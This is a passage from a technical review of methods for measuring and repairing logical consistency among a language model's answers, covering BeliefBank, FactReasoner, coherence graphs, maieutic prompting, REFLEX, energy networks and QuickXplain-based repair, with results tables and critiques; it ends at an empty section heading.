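Even checking only pairs takes many model readings. BeliefBank has about 149 facts for each animal or plant, which make about 11,000 pairs, or 22,000 readings if the NLI model reads each pair in both orders. For all 85 entities, that is almost 1.9 million readings. Preparing the answers and relations for the seven entities used in tuning took up to two hours on one graphics card, so all 85 might take a day. Solving is faster, averaging less than 20 milliseconds per question, although one batch of questions reached the time limit. *FactCorrector* (2026), a system for correcting long answers, also reasons over a similar kind of graph and solves each instance in under 0.05 seconds.

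To reduce computation, He and colleagues list the option of comparing each claim only with the K claims most similar to it. With K = 10, the number of pairs falls from 11,000 to at most 1,490. This may miss conflicts between claims that don't resemble each other closely enough to be compared.

Checking large numbers of pairs also produces false alarms. If an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of 11,000 pairs, the solver receives 110 false constraints about one animal. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much such errors matter. The system splits a long answer into short claims, retrieves passages about each claim, and links claims and passages in a factor graph much like ConCoRD's. The table shows its F1 with two relation models on 157 biographies that people had checked claim by claim.

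| Pairs compared | Small NLI model | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| each claim with its own passages | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| each claim with every passage | 0.53 | 0.83 |

More comparisons helped the large model but hurt the small one. The small model marked about 16 of the 31 claims in an average biography as contradicted, while the large model marked two. But the large model takes much more compute to run. With 31 claims and three passages for each, comparing every claim with every passage takes up to 2,883 prompts, while comparing each claim with only its own passages takes 93.

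ConCoRD returns the single best combination of answers, while FactReasoner adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which a claim is true to get the claim's probability. In one of FactReasoner's examples, a passage supports a claim with confidence 0.8 and another contradicts it with confidence 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. A third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59. A tester can see from these probabilities that the claim is in doubt, but couldn't see that from a yes or no.

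### Coherence graphs

Huntsman and Thomas use a large model to label all the pairs in one prompt. The result is a coherence graph, in which each node is a proposition and each link has a weight, positive if the two propositions fit together and negative if they clash. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who drew such graphs by hand to model how people weigh evidence. A program then splits the propositions into an accepted group and a rejected group:

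coherence = −(sum of the weights of all links between the two groups)

For the swallow, let "bird" and "wings" have a link of +1, and let "fish" have a link of −1 to each of them. Putting "bird" and "wings" on one side and "fish" on the other cuts both negative links and gives a coherence of 2. Every other split gives 0. Finding the split with the highest coherence is the MAX-CUT problem, a special case of MaxSAT.

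The graph differs from ConCoRD in two ways. It contains no confidences, so accepting "fish" and rejecting "bird" and "wings" also scores 2, and somebody has to mark at least one proposition as established. A negative link also means that exactly one of the two propositions is true, whereas an NLI contradiction means that at most one is. "A pine is a bird" and "a pine is a fish" are both false, but a negative link between them adds to the coherence score only if exactly one is accepted.

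Huntsman and Thomas tested whether models can rebuild a graph from sentences written to match it, such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". They used 76 graphs, each with 5 to 23 propositions. Half were sparse, with about a fifth of the possible links, and half were dense, with about three-quarters. The models they tested were from 2024 and early 2025.

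| Model | Sparse graphs | Dense graphs |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The score is a micro-averaged F1 over three labels (consistent, inconsistent and unrelated). If it covers every pair, it equals the share of pairs labeled correctly, and labeling every pair unrelated would score about 0.80 on a sparse graph and 0.27 on a dense one. The best models would then be well above this baseline on dense graphs but only modestly above it on sparse ones, where GPT-4o would be below it.

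On one simple problem, a small NLI model wrongly labeled two statements as contradictory when they said that two different things lacked the same property. It made no mistakes when the statements were rewritten in formal logic. The accuracy of pairwise labeling may therefore depend on wording that doesn't affect the logic.

In a separate case study, ChatGPT 4 rated 36 pairs of propositions from a graph that Thagard had drawn by hand, about the decision of a US warship's captain to fire on an airliner in 1988. Huntsman and Thomas conclude that the model outperformed a skilled human. The evidence is thin, because they themselves judged the largest disagreements between the model and Thagard's graph. One of these concerned "the aircraft was an F-14" and "the aircraft was taking off", which are plainly compatible. Huntsman acknowledges in a later paper that Thagard recognized this and marked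 them as inconsistent for technical reasons.

*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) runs the whole process on real debates. One model extracts the main propositions from a transcript, and another rates the related pairs from 0 to 10. The program usually runs the rating prompt 25 to 50 times and takes the median weight for each pair, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time.

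The program mostly separated the Athenian claims from the Melian ones in Thucydides' account of the Athenians threatening the island of Melos. But it put the Athenian warning that hope is unreliable among the Melian claims, next to the claim that war's unpredictability offers hope. Huntsman takes this as a sign that the warning fits the Melian position. It could just as well be the result of a bad link, and there is no independent labeling to check it against.

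### Translating answers instead of comparing them

Salla and colleagues avoid pairwise labels by having a language model translate each answer into a formal language and a solver check all the translations together. They keep the formal language simple to reduce translation errors, and the system standardizes the names and the use of "not" after translation. A set of 150 answers needs 150 translations instead of about 11,000 comparisons, and the solver can find a conflict among any number of answers, including the one about wugs.

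Translation alone doesn't supply background knowledge, however. If one answer becomes "Rex is a poodle" and another "Rex is not a dog", the solver finds no conflict unless another clause links poodles to dogs. Salla and colleagues work with case files that state the relevant facts. Everyday questions have no such file. An NLI model can supply the missing knowledge from its training, though that knowledge may be wrong.

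## What if the model supplies its own rules?

Hand-written rules cover only the subjects their writers chose, and an NLI model adds knowledge that the model under test may not have. A tester can avoid both problems by getting the rules from the model under test. Researchers developed three main designs between 2021 and 2023, each making the model check more of its own output than the last.

### Links found by editing the model

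Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, found links between answers without asking the model for rules. They adjusted a model's weights until it reversed one answer, asked all the other questions again, and drew an arrow from the reversed answer to every answer that had changed. They repeated this for every statement. An arrow shows that changing one answer changed another, whether or not the two are logically connected.

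The model was RoBERTa-base (about 125 million parameters), trained to judge whether statements are true or false. One graph used claims from FEVER, and the other used LeapOfThought, a dataset that pairs each fact with a claim whose truth depends on it, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain".

| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
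| Share of possible arrows | 1.7% | 13% |
| Incoming arrows for the most affected 5% of answers | over 1,088 | over 5,347 |
| If A changes B and B changes C, how often A changes C | 66.6% | 24.4% |

On average, reversing one answer changed about 180 others on FEVER and about 1,120 on LeapOfThought. When Hase and colleagues inspected parts of the FEVER graph, they found the connections essentially random. In one chain, a claim about which album contains the song "Hot Right Now" affects a claim about when the singer Bessie Smith died, which affects a claim about who wrote *Despicable Me 2*. The first claim also affects the last, so the chain is transitive even though the three claims are unrelated.

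Hase and colleagues would expect a logically consistent model to score 100% on the last row of the table, unless some other answer explains the links. But fragile answers, which change after almost any edit, could also produce a high score. Chains of arrows tend to end at fragile answers, and a direct arrow to such an answer is likely to exist too. Based on the table, fragility alone would give LeapOfThought a score of at least 23%, close to the observed 24.4%. For FEVER the minimum is only 4%, so the figures don't show how much of the 66.6% is due to fragility.

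They also tested ordinary logical consistency on LeapOfThought. When the model accepted the fact, it answered correctly about the claim 85.6% of the time. When it got the claim wrong, it should have denied the fact, but it did so only 16.5% of the time. In terms of τ, the same rules have a violation rate of about 14% read forwards and 83% read backwards. The rates differ because the model accepted about 94% of the facts but got only about 16% of the claims wrong.

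The graph also depends on how the tester edits the model. In a separate test on LeapOfThought, correcting one answer changed 4.5% of other answers with one editing method and 6.5% with another. Building the FEVER graph took 25 hours on one graphics card.

### Explanations for both answers

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, got the links from the model's own explanations. They asked GPT-3 to explain both why a statement is true and why it is false, regardless of which answer it preferred. For example, given "War cannot have a tie? True, because", it wrote that a war always has a victor and a loser.

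GPT-3's judgments were often unreliable. For example, it accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". So the system asks the model about each explanation and its negation, and keeps the explanation if the model accepts one and denies the other. Otherwise, it asks the model for further explanations for and against the explanation, and discards any branch that still fails the test at the second level. The tree has at most 18 explanations, with three for each answer at the first level and one for and one against each of those at the second.

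Two formulas set the weights for a MaxSAT solver:

belief weight = (p − q) ÷ (p + q)

link weight = r ÷ (r + s)

Here p is the probability that the model calls the explanation true, and q is the probability that it calls the explanation's negation true. The model writes the explanation with probability r after the answer that the explanation supports, and with probability s after the opposite answer.

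Suppose the statement is "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars". The model's explanation for "false" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek, with a belief weight of 0.8 and a link weight of 0.75. Its explanation for "true" is that Kirk commands a starship, with a belief weight of 0.5 and a link weight of 0.6. (The numbers and the starship are invented.)

| Kirk is part of Star Wars | Cheapest clause to break | Penalty |
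|---|---|---|
| true | the link from "Star Trek character" to "false" | 0.75 |
| false | the belief that Kirk commands a starship | 0.5 |

The solver correctly chooses "false", but it also rejects the true statement that Kirk commands a starship, because that carries a smaller penalty than breaking the link from starships to Star Wars. The system never queried the model on whether commanding a starship makes someone part of Star Wars. The link's weight measures only which answer the explanation is more likely to follow, and an explanation that fits both answers equally well still gets a weight of 0.5. Kassner and colleagues criticize the method because the model may not judge the resulting rules true when queried about them.

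On Com2Sense, a set of commonsense statements, GPT-3 was 58.1% accurate when it answered directly and 65.6% accurate when it used the tree with its own links. Replacing those links with labels from an NLI model raised accuracy to 72.5%, the best result of any version. So nearly half of the total improvement came from using the NLI model's rules instead of GPT-3's.

Com2Sense also measures consistency by pairing statements that look alike but have opposite answers. On the test questions, the best version got 75.0% of statements right and both statements in a pair right 68.7% of the time, so it must have given opposite answers, as it should, to about 87% of pairs. UnifiedQA, a model trained on the dataset, was almost as accurate (71.3%) but gave opposite answers to only about 60% of pairs.

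### REFLEX

The 2023 system of Kassner and colleagues, called REFLEX, makes the model check its rules as well as its statements. The model was Entailer, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, which can answer yes/no questions, write premises for a conclusion and rate whether the premises imply it. REFLEX takes these steps for a multiple-choice question:

1. Turn each option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
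2. Ask the model whether the statement is true, and store the answer and its confidence.
3. Write the negation, add a rule that exactly one of the two is true, and process the negation in the same way.
4. Ask the model for premises that together would imply the statement, such as that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle.
5. Ask the model whether the premises imply the statement, and store this as a rule with its confidence.
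6. Repeat from step 2 for each premise, to a maximum depth of five.
7. Add the rules about the options (at least one is true, and preferably only one), and run a MaxSAT solver.

REFLEX computes its penalties by rescaling the model's confidence c. Changing an answer adds a penalty of e^(9(c − 1)), and breaking an implication adds 1.02 × e^(36(c − 1)).

| Confidence | Changing the answer | Breaking the implication |
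|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Changing an answer on which the model is undecided adds almost nothing to the total penalty, and an implication that the model rates at 0.9 has almost no influence. In the whale example, the solver would correctly keep "mammal" and give up "fish" and "gills", because giving up "mammal" adds 0.91 and giving up the other two adds only 0.05. Breaking the rule about a statement and its negation adds 1.1, more than changing any single answer, but REFLEX ignores that rule when the model's scores for the two are within 0.3 of each other. Accepting two options adds 0.98.

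One of the paper's questions is which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. The model accepted both options and was more confident about the spider, but it also accepted that spiders don't give live birth. It accepted that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal, which together imply that giraffes give live birth. Suppose the penalties are 0.8 for changing "spiders give live birth", 0.7 for "giraffes give live birth", 0.6 for "spiders do not give live birth", and 0.9 for each premise about mammals and for the rule that joins them.

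| Answers changed | Price of the changes | Weight of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| spiders do | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| spiders do not | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| giraffes do, spiders do not | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The solver chooses the giraffe. Without the graph, the system would have picked the spider, because it was the option with the highest confidence.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with 339, 500 and 784 questions respectively.

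| Dataset | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy hardly changed, with about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz.

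As in BeliefBank, the solver and the score use much the same rules, so some rise in consistency was almost guaranteed. Most of the rise came from the rules about negations. On the questions used for tuning, consistency was 87.5% for the model alone and 96.1% with REFLEX. It was 90.4% when the solver ran without the negation rules, 93.8% without the implications, and 95.8% without the rules about options.

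### Why accuracy did not rise as in BeliefBank

Repair raised the F1 of Macaw's answers by 16.5 points in BeliefBank. Kassner and colleagues don't explain why REFLEX did so much less for accuracy, but their paper contains some clues.

BeliefBank scored every statement, so each of Macaw's false yes answers lowered its score, but REFLEX's accuracy score covers only the chosen option. The model alone already picks the option with the highest confidence, so it can accept two incompatible options without lowering its score. The REFLEX paper doesn't report whether the hundreds of other statements in each graph became more accurate.

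BeliefBank's rules brought in outside knowledge, while REFLEX gets its premises and rules from the same model as the answers, so mistakes can support one another. In one example, the model correctly labeled false the statement that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. But it labeled true the statements that a river delta is a reservoir and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

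A review of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong found two main causes, each in about 30% of cases. In one, the model had not generated a rule that the right answer needed. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human can't survive losing a lung, because the graph didn't include the fact that people have two. In the other, the solver failed to correct a false belief because the model was too confident in it or the graph held too little evidence against it. Bad rules caused about 10% of the errors. One such rule was that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and spiders are animals. The review left out questions that REFLEX answered correctly, so it can't show how many answers the repairs fixed or spoiled.

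Some of REFLEX's apparent gain comes from tuning. It raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.8% on the questions that Kassner and colleagues used to set nine parameters, but gained only half a point on new questions from the same dataset.

A solver also needs confidences that separate true statements from false ones. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this on labeled statements. The model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of the true statements, but also to 32% of the false ones. Confidence that high should therefore only about double the odds that a statement is true, whereas ConCoRD would treat a confidence of 0.95 as odds of 19 to 1.

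Their system also builds a tree of related statements from the model, with most of the links coming from an NLI model. It then converts each confidence score into the evidence that score provides and calculates the probability that the original statement is true. Compared with GPT-3.5's raw confidence, this raised the chance of ranking a true statement above a false one from 75.5% to 79.1% on one dataset and from 76.0% to 79.4% on another. These results suggest that a model's own graph can improve accuracy a little if the method allows for overconfidence. Maieutic prompting did worse than raw confidence on both datasets, with F1 scores of 27 against 42 and 35 against 54.

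### Different models, different graphs

A graph built from a model's own rules measures whether the model's answers are consistent with each other and with those rules. If a model answers that spiders are rodents and supplies the rule that rodents give live birth, it can also answer that spiders give live birth and score perfectly.

Comparing two models is harder, because each is scored on its own rules. Suppose model A generates ten simple rules and breaks one, for a consistency of 90%. Model B generates the same ten rules and also breaks one, then generates 30 harder rules and breaks six. Its consistency is 33/40, or 82.5%. Model B does just as well on the shared rules and scores lower only because it generated the additional ones.

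Graph size depends on both the settings and the model. REFLEX reports an average of more than 350 nodes per question in its main text, but its appendix says that graphs typically contain about 600. A graph of either size is much more likely to contain a contradiction than a maieutic tree with 18 explanations.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Mittal asked four models from 2024 and 2025 for their rules about 45 categories of harmful request, then measured how often each model's responses followed its own rules, without building belief graphs. The four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the categories.

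| Model | Consistency with its own rules | Categories with a rule too vague to test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0 |

The score for o4-mini leaves out the 13 categories with vague rules. Counting each as zero would lower the score to 0.57, about the same as GPT-4.1's. That would be too harsh, since giving a vague rule isn't the same as breaking one, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the excluded categories.

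GPT-4.1 may have had an easier test for a different reason. In 32 categories, its stated rule was that its response would depend on how the user framed the request. For rules of this type, the published violation counts suggest that the scoring left out the reworded versions of the harmful requests. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests but only 23% of the reworded ones, so this omission would have raised its score.

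A tester could reduce the problem by pooling the rules from every model, asking every model about every statement, and scoring all the models on the same list. The denominators of τ would still differ, because each model accepts different conditions, but no model could improve its score by generating fewer rules.

### Rules that the model rejects

A model may not accept the rules in a pooled list, which is also the problem with outside rules. If a model denies that all birds can fly, it doesn't contradict itself by saying that a penguin is a bird that can't fly. A score that counts this as a violation measures disagreement with the person who wrote the rule. This is the best argument for asking the model about each rule, as REFLEX does.

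REFLEX's consistency score follows this principle only in part. A rule that the model rates at 0.5 adds almost nothing to the solver's penalty, but by the published formula it counts as much in τ as a rule rated at 0.99. The solver can also break a rule to keep the answers. In one of the paper's examples, it rejects a bad rule because changing an answer would add a larger penalty. REFLEX then deletes all the broken rules, so the remaining graph is always consistent and would always have a τ of zero.

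The defense therefore works only if the model rejects a rule before anyone finds a conflict. Otherwise, a model could escape any contradiction by giving up the rule. A tester can guard against this by asking about the rule separately and adding the reply to the set of answers. If the model accepts the premises, accepts that they imply the conclusion, and denies the conclusion, these answers form a minimal conflict set, like the three statements about Rex. If the model rejects the rule, there is no conflict, but the tester should report how often this happens, because a model could avoid all such conflicts by rejecting every rule.

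Some rules should apply regardless of what the model replies. Nobody can reasonably reject the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The same goes for an implication whose premises are complete. For example, if all rodents give live birth and spiders are rodents, then spiders give live birth. A model that accepts the premises but rejects the implication has made a logical mistake.

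Training raises a similar issue. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model for agreement between its explanations and its behavior. In one setting, training changes the model's stated rules for handling requests so that they better predict which requests it refuses. The rules become more informative for users, but agreement improves because the rules change to fit the behavior. A tester who measured only agreement couldn't tell whether the model had started following its old rules or had changed them to match what it already did.

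### Graphs from newer models

Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with larger models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA but did not test this. The closest work from 2026 uses related statements for other purposes, so its results can't be compared with REFLEX's 96% consistency score.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) builds belief graphs to simulate people whom someone is trying to persuade. Gemini 3 Flash writes four beliefs related to a proposition and draws arrows between them. A smaller model, based on Llama 3.1, then scores all 32 true/false combinations of the five statements. Every graph starts with five statements, which removes much of the difference in size between graphs, but the program then deletes arrows whose effect is close to zero or changes inconsistently with context. The program also takes all its probabilities from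 one distribution over the 32 combinations, so they are coherent even if the models' answers are not.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses related facts instead of rules written by the model. It estimates whether a model's correct answer to a question belongs to a structured set of beliefs, given that the model also answers related questions correctly. The tester has to know the right answers to those related questions, so the estimate depends on accuracy as well as consistency.

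## Can a model judge a whole set without written constraints?

REFLEX gets its rules from the model under test, but it still writes down every rule so that a solver can check it. A tester could skip that step by asking a model to judge the whole set of statements. Researchers have tried training a small network to score whole sets, and they have tried asking a large language model about smaller and smaller parts of a set.

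### A score learned from examples

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a network to read a set of statements and output one number, the set's energy. A set counts as consistent if its energy is below a threshold. The network is a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, and it reads the statements shuffled and joined into a single text.

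Each training step compares a consistent set, C, with an inconsistent one, I, which may be the same set with one answer changed. The penalty is:

loss = max(0, energy of C − energy of I + α)

The margin α is 0.01. If C has an energy of 0.300 and I has 0.305, the loss is 0.005, and training pushes the two energies apart. Once I is at least 0.01 above C, the loss is zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies, so an energy of 0.3 has no fixed meaning, and the threshold has to come from a separate batch of labeled sets.

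Song and colleagues also merge pairs of consistent (C) and inconsistent (I) sets, which gives CC, CI and II. Six of their eight comparisons train the network to score C and CC below I, CI and II. The other two train it to score CI below I and I below II.

This ranking doesn't match any of the earlier measures. If each inconsistent set needs one change, the repair distance is 1 for both I and CI, since adding consistent statements fixes nothing, but the network learns to score CI lower. Dividing the repair distance by the number of statements would put CI below I, but it would make I and II equal if the sets are the same size. Energy therefore depends on both the amount of contradiction and its density, and a tester can't convert it into a number of mistakes.

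Merging also works only if two consistent sets stay consistent when joined, and they may not. One dataset consists of questions about photographs with the photographs removed, so a set about a brown desk could be joined to a set about a white desk. Unless something prevents such mergers, some of the labels are wrong.

### The two datasets

Set-LConVQA comes from the rule-generated part of ConVQA, a dataset of questions about images. A consistent set might contain the answers "brown" to "What color is the desk?", "yes" to "Is the desk brown?" and "no" to "Is the desk pink?" Changing the last answer to "yes" makes the set inconsistent. Every inconsistent set in this dataset contains two answers that conflict even without the others.

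Set-SNLI is supposed to be harder. Song and colleagues took pairs of sentences from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, had GPT-4o mini write their negations, and combined the sentences using 51 logical templates. The paper's opening example shows the kind of conflict they wanted:

- The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
- It doesn't arrive at 8.
- It doesn't arrive at 9.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. But 12 of the 17 templates for inconsistent sets include two sentences that already conflict because of what they mean. In the paper's sample from the dataset, for example, the sentence that no couple is walking together contradicts the sentence that either a couple is walking hand in hand or a couple is walking together. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the sets where the contradiction takes three sentences.

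Sets in both datasets have about 3.4 statements on average. The training data contain 6,754 sets of each kind for Set-LConVQA and 6,225 for Set-SNLI, and the test data contain 200 of each kind per dataset. The test also merges up to four sets at a time, which gives 14 types, from a single consistent set to four inconsistent ones.

### Why judging pair by pair flags too many sets

Song and colleagues compared two ways of using each judge. The judge read either the whole set at once or each pair of statements separately. In the pairwise version, the set counted as inconsistent if the judge labeled any pair inconsistent. The table shows Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "consistent" and "inconsistent". A judge that always answers "inconsistent" scores 0.416. The two trained networks learned from the same dataset they were tested on, and the language models reasoned step by step.

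| Judge | Set-LConVQA, pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.919 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.577 | 0.985 | 0.490 | 0.973 |
| Energy network | 0.697 | 0.987 | 0.563 | 0.981 |

The low scores for checking pairs on Set-LConVQA come mainly from false alarms. Missed three-way conflicts can't explain them, because every conflict there involves a pair. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of compatible pairs, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects a consistent set grows with the number of pairs.

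| Statements in the set | Pairs | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 7 | 21 | 19% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 14 | 91 | 60% |

Merging four sets gives about 14 statements, or about 90 pairs, so a judge that is right on 99% of pairs would still reject most consistent merged sets. The trained networks may also have been handicapped because they learned only from pairs within a single set, while most pairs in a merged set come from different sets and are unrelated.

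One possible fix is to tolerate some flagged pairs. Song and colleagues found that the trained networks scored best when the program allowed between 20% and 40% of the pairs to be flagged. They call this unsound. For example, 14 statements form 91 pairs, so a tolerance of 20% allows 18 flagged pairs, and a set with one real contradiction would pass.

o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, did much better on pairs than GPT-4o did on Set-LConVQA. So part of the problem is the quality of the judge, and a sufficiently accurate one could work through pairs without many false alarms.

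Reading the whole set has the opposite weakness. When Song and colleagues merged three consistent sets with one inconsistent set from Set-LConVQA, GPT-4o judged the result correctly only 29% of the time. Its Macro-F1 still looks good because this is only one of 14 types of set.

### What the network learned

Song and colleagues emphasize that their small network beats much larger models. It leads o3-mini by about one point on Set-LConVQA. On Set-SNLI it leads by six points, but it had trained on thousands of sets built from the same templates.

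The networks scored poorly on unfamiliar data. The one trained on Set-LConVQA scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, barely better than always answering "inconsistent", and the one trained on Set-SNLI scored 0.508 on Set-LConVQA. This suggests each network learned the patterns of its own dataset, not a general idea of what can be true together. Training on both datasets gave scores of 0.969 and 0.941. Further training on just 200 sets from the other dataset raised the scores to 0.727 on Set-SNLI and 0.914 on Set-LConVQA, so adapting a trained network takes fewer labels than starting again.

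The ordinary classifier, trained to output a label for each set, was almost as good as the energy network at spotting inconsistent sets. The energy network was better at finding the statements that caused the inconsistency. To find them, a program tries removing each statement in turn, scores the remaining set, and drops the statement whose removal gives the lowest energy. It repeats this until the network classifies the remaining set as consistent. The number of statements dropped is a rough estimate of the repair distance.

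On merged sets from Set-LConVQA, the energy network found exactly the right statements 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the classifier, 73% for GPT-4o and 71% for o3-mini. The classifier's results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the gap between it and the energy network is uncertain. o3-mini flagged nearly every wrong answer (recall 0.997) but also flagged many correct ones (precision 0.776).

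### Searching for a conflict with QuickXplain

The second approach needs no training. He and colleagues, whose paper appeared first as *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* and later as *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, give a large model some statements and ask for one word, "consistent" or "inconsistent". Their method, QXR, works like this:

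1. Ask the model about the whole set, and stop if it is consistent.
2. If not, narrow the set down to a minimal conflict set.
3. Delete a small group of statements that includes a member of every conflict found (a hitting set).
4. Go back to step 1 with the statements that remain.

Step 2 uses QuickXplain, a search method that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. It splits the statements into two halves and checks whether the conflict survives without the first half. Suppose the set contains the three statements about the train and one irrelevant one:

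1. The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
2. The train has six carriages.
3. The train does not arrive at 8.
4. The train does not arrive at 9.

| Statements shown to the model | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | inconsistent | there is a conflict |
| 3, 4 | consistent | the conflict needs 1 or 2 |
| 2, 3, 4 | consistent | it needs 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | inconsistent | it doesn't need 2 |
| 1 | consistent | it also needs 3 or 4 |
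| 1, 4 | consistent | it needs 3 |
| 1, 3 | consistent | it needs 4 |

After seven questions, the search returns statements 1, 3 and 4. Comparing all six pairs would have found nothing. QXR then deletes one of the three and checks the rest.

Anyone implementing this should use the later version of the paper. The pseudocode in the first version does not check whether the statements outside the part being searched are inconsistent on their own. A program that followed it literally would return all four statements, including the one about the carriages.

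### How many questions the search takes

With a reliable judge, the number of questions that QXR asks grows at most in proportion to:

rounds × groups × k × log N

Here N is the number of statements and k is the size of the largest conflict. A tester can divide the statements into groups, for example by topic, and search each group separately. He and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of questions needed to find a single hidden conflict. For example, 32 statements form 496 possible pairs, and each verdict can at best halve the possibilities, so no method can always find the conflicting pair in fewer than nine questions.

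Based on its pseudocode, QuickXplain needs at most 19 questions to find a conflicting pair among 32 statements, if the program remembers earlier verdicts. Comparing every pair takes 496 questions. The saving in text read is smaller, because most of QuickXplain's questions include many statements. If the set contains four such conflicts, the judge could read more text than it would by comparing every pair.

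He and colleagues put all the statements in a single group in their experiments, which makes the hitting-set step almost trivial. Each round finds one conflict, and deleting any one of its members resolves it. The greedy rule gives no basis for choosing which member to delete, and it doesn't account for whether a statement also belongs to conflicts that the search hasn't found yet.

In the swallow example, "fish" conflicts with "bird" and with "no gills", and deleting "fish" fixes both conflicts. If the first round finds the conflict with "bird" and deletes "bird", the second round has to delete another answer. QXR would then make two deletions when the repair distance is 1. The greedy method is guaranteed to stay within a known factor of the smallest repair for the conflicts listed in one round, but not for the whole run. The VitaminC test doesn't reveal this weakness, because its conflicts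 never overlap.

### Gains and losses against a single prompt

He et al. compared QXR with a single prompt that shows the model every claim and asks it to list claims that could all be true together. The table shows VitaminC results from the first version of the paper, for models from 2024 and 2025. Precision is the share of kept claims that belong in the consistent set, and recall is the share of that set that the method kept.

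| Model | Precision, one prompt | Precision, QXR | Recall, one prompt | Recall, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.854 | 0.975 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.956 | 0.938 | 0.877 | 0.983 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.730 | 0.990 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.995 |
| Mistral Large | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.603 | 0.978 |

With a single prompt, the models discarded many valid claims, which He and colleagues call "panic-prunes". The later version of the paper reports the same problem in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, which had a recall of 0.574 with one prompt and 0.968 with QXR. At those rates, it would discard about 13 of 30 valid claims with one prompt and about one with QXR.

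Precision fell slightly for four of the five models in the table, so QXR was a little more likely to leave a contradictory claim in place.

F1 combines precision and recall, but a program that deletes nothing would still score high on this test. A typical group has 30 claims, about four of them planted contradictions, so the program would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.87 and an F1 of 0.93. Four of the five models scored lower than that with one prompt. QXR scored between 0.960 and 0.981, only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than deleting nothing.

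The wording of the single prompt may explain some of the over-pruning. He and colleagues describe it as a request for the largest consistent list, but the prompt they print asks only for claims "that are mutually consistent", which a short list satisfies. They also tried other prompts, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but recall mostly stayed low. Taking a majority vote over several answers lowered recall for all five models. None of the printed prompts asks for the largest list, so the effect of asking for it remains untested.

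QXR sometimes scores lower than a single prompt. On FEVER, it raised F1 for all five of the older models, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.989 with one prompt and 0.964 with QXR. On RAMDocs, which tests models on retrieved documents that disagree, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.882 with one prompt to 0.870 with QXR. These losses are small, and they make sense when one prompt already works well, because QXR asks dozens of questions per group and any of them could produce a wrong verdict. If a run asks 90 questions and each has a 1% chance of a mistake, about 60% of runs will include at least one mistake.

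VitaminC and FEVER are poor tests of whether the method can find conflicts among three or more claims, its main selling point, because every planted conflict in both involves just two. In the first version of the paper, QXR raised F1 from 0.644 to 0.724 on synthetic data that mixes two-way and three-way conflicts, but about a third of the claims it kept did not belong in the consistent set. The score covers both kinds of conflict together, so it doesn't show how many of the three-way conflicts QXR found.

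### A judge that changes its mind

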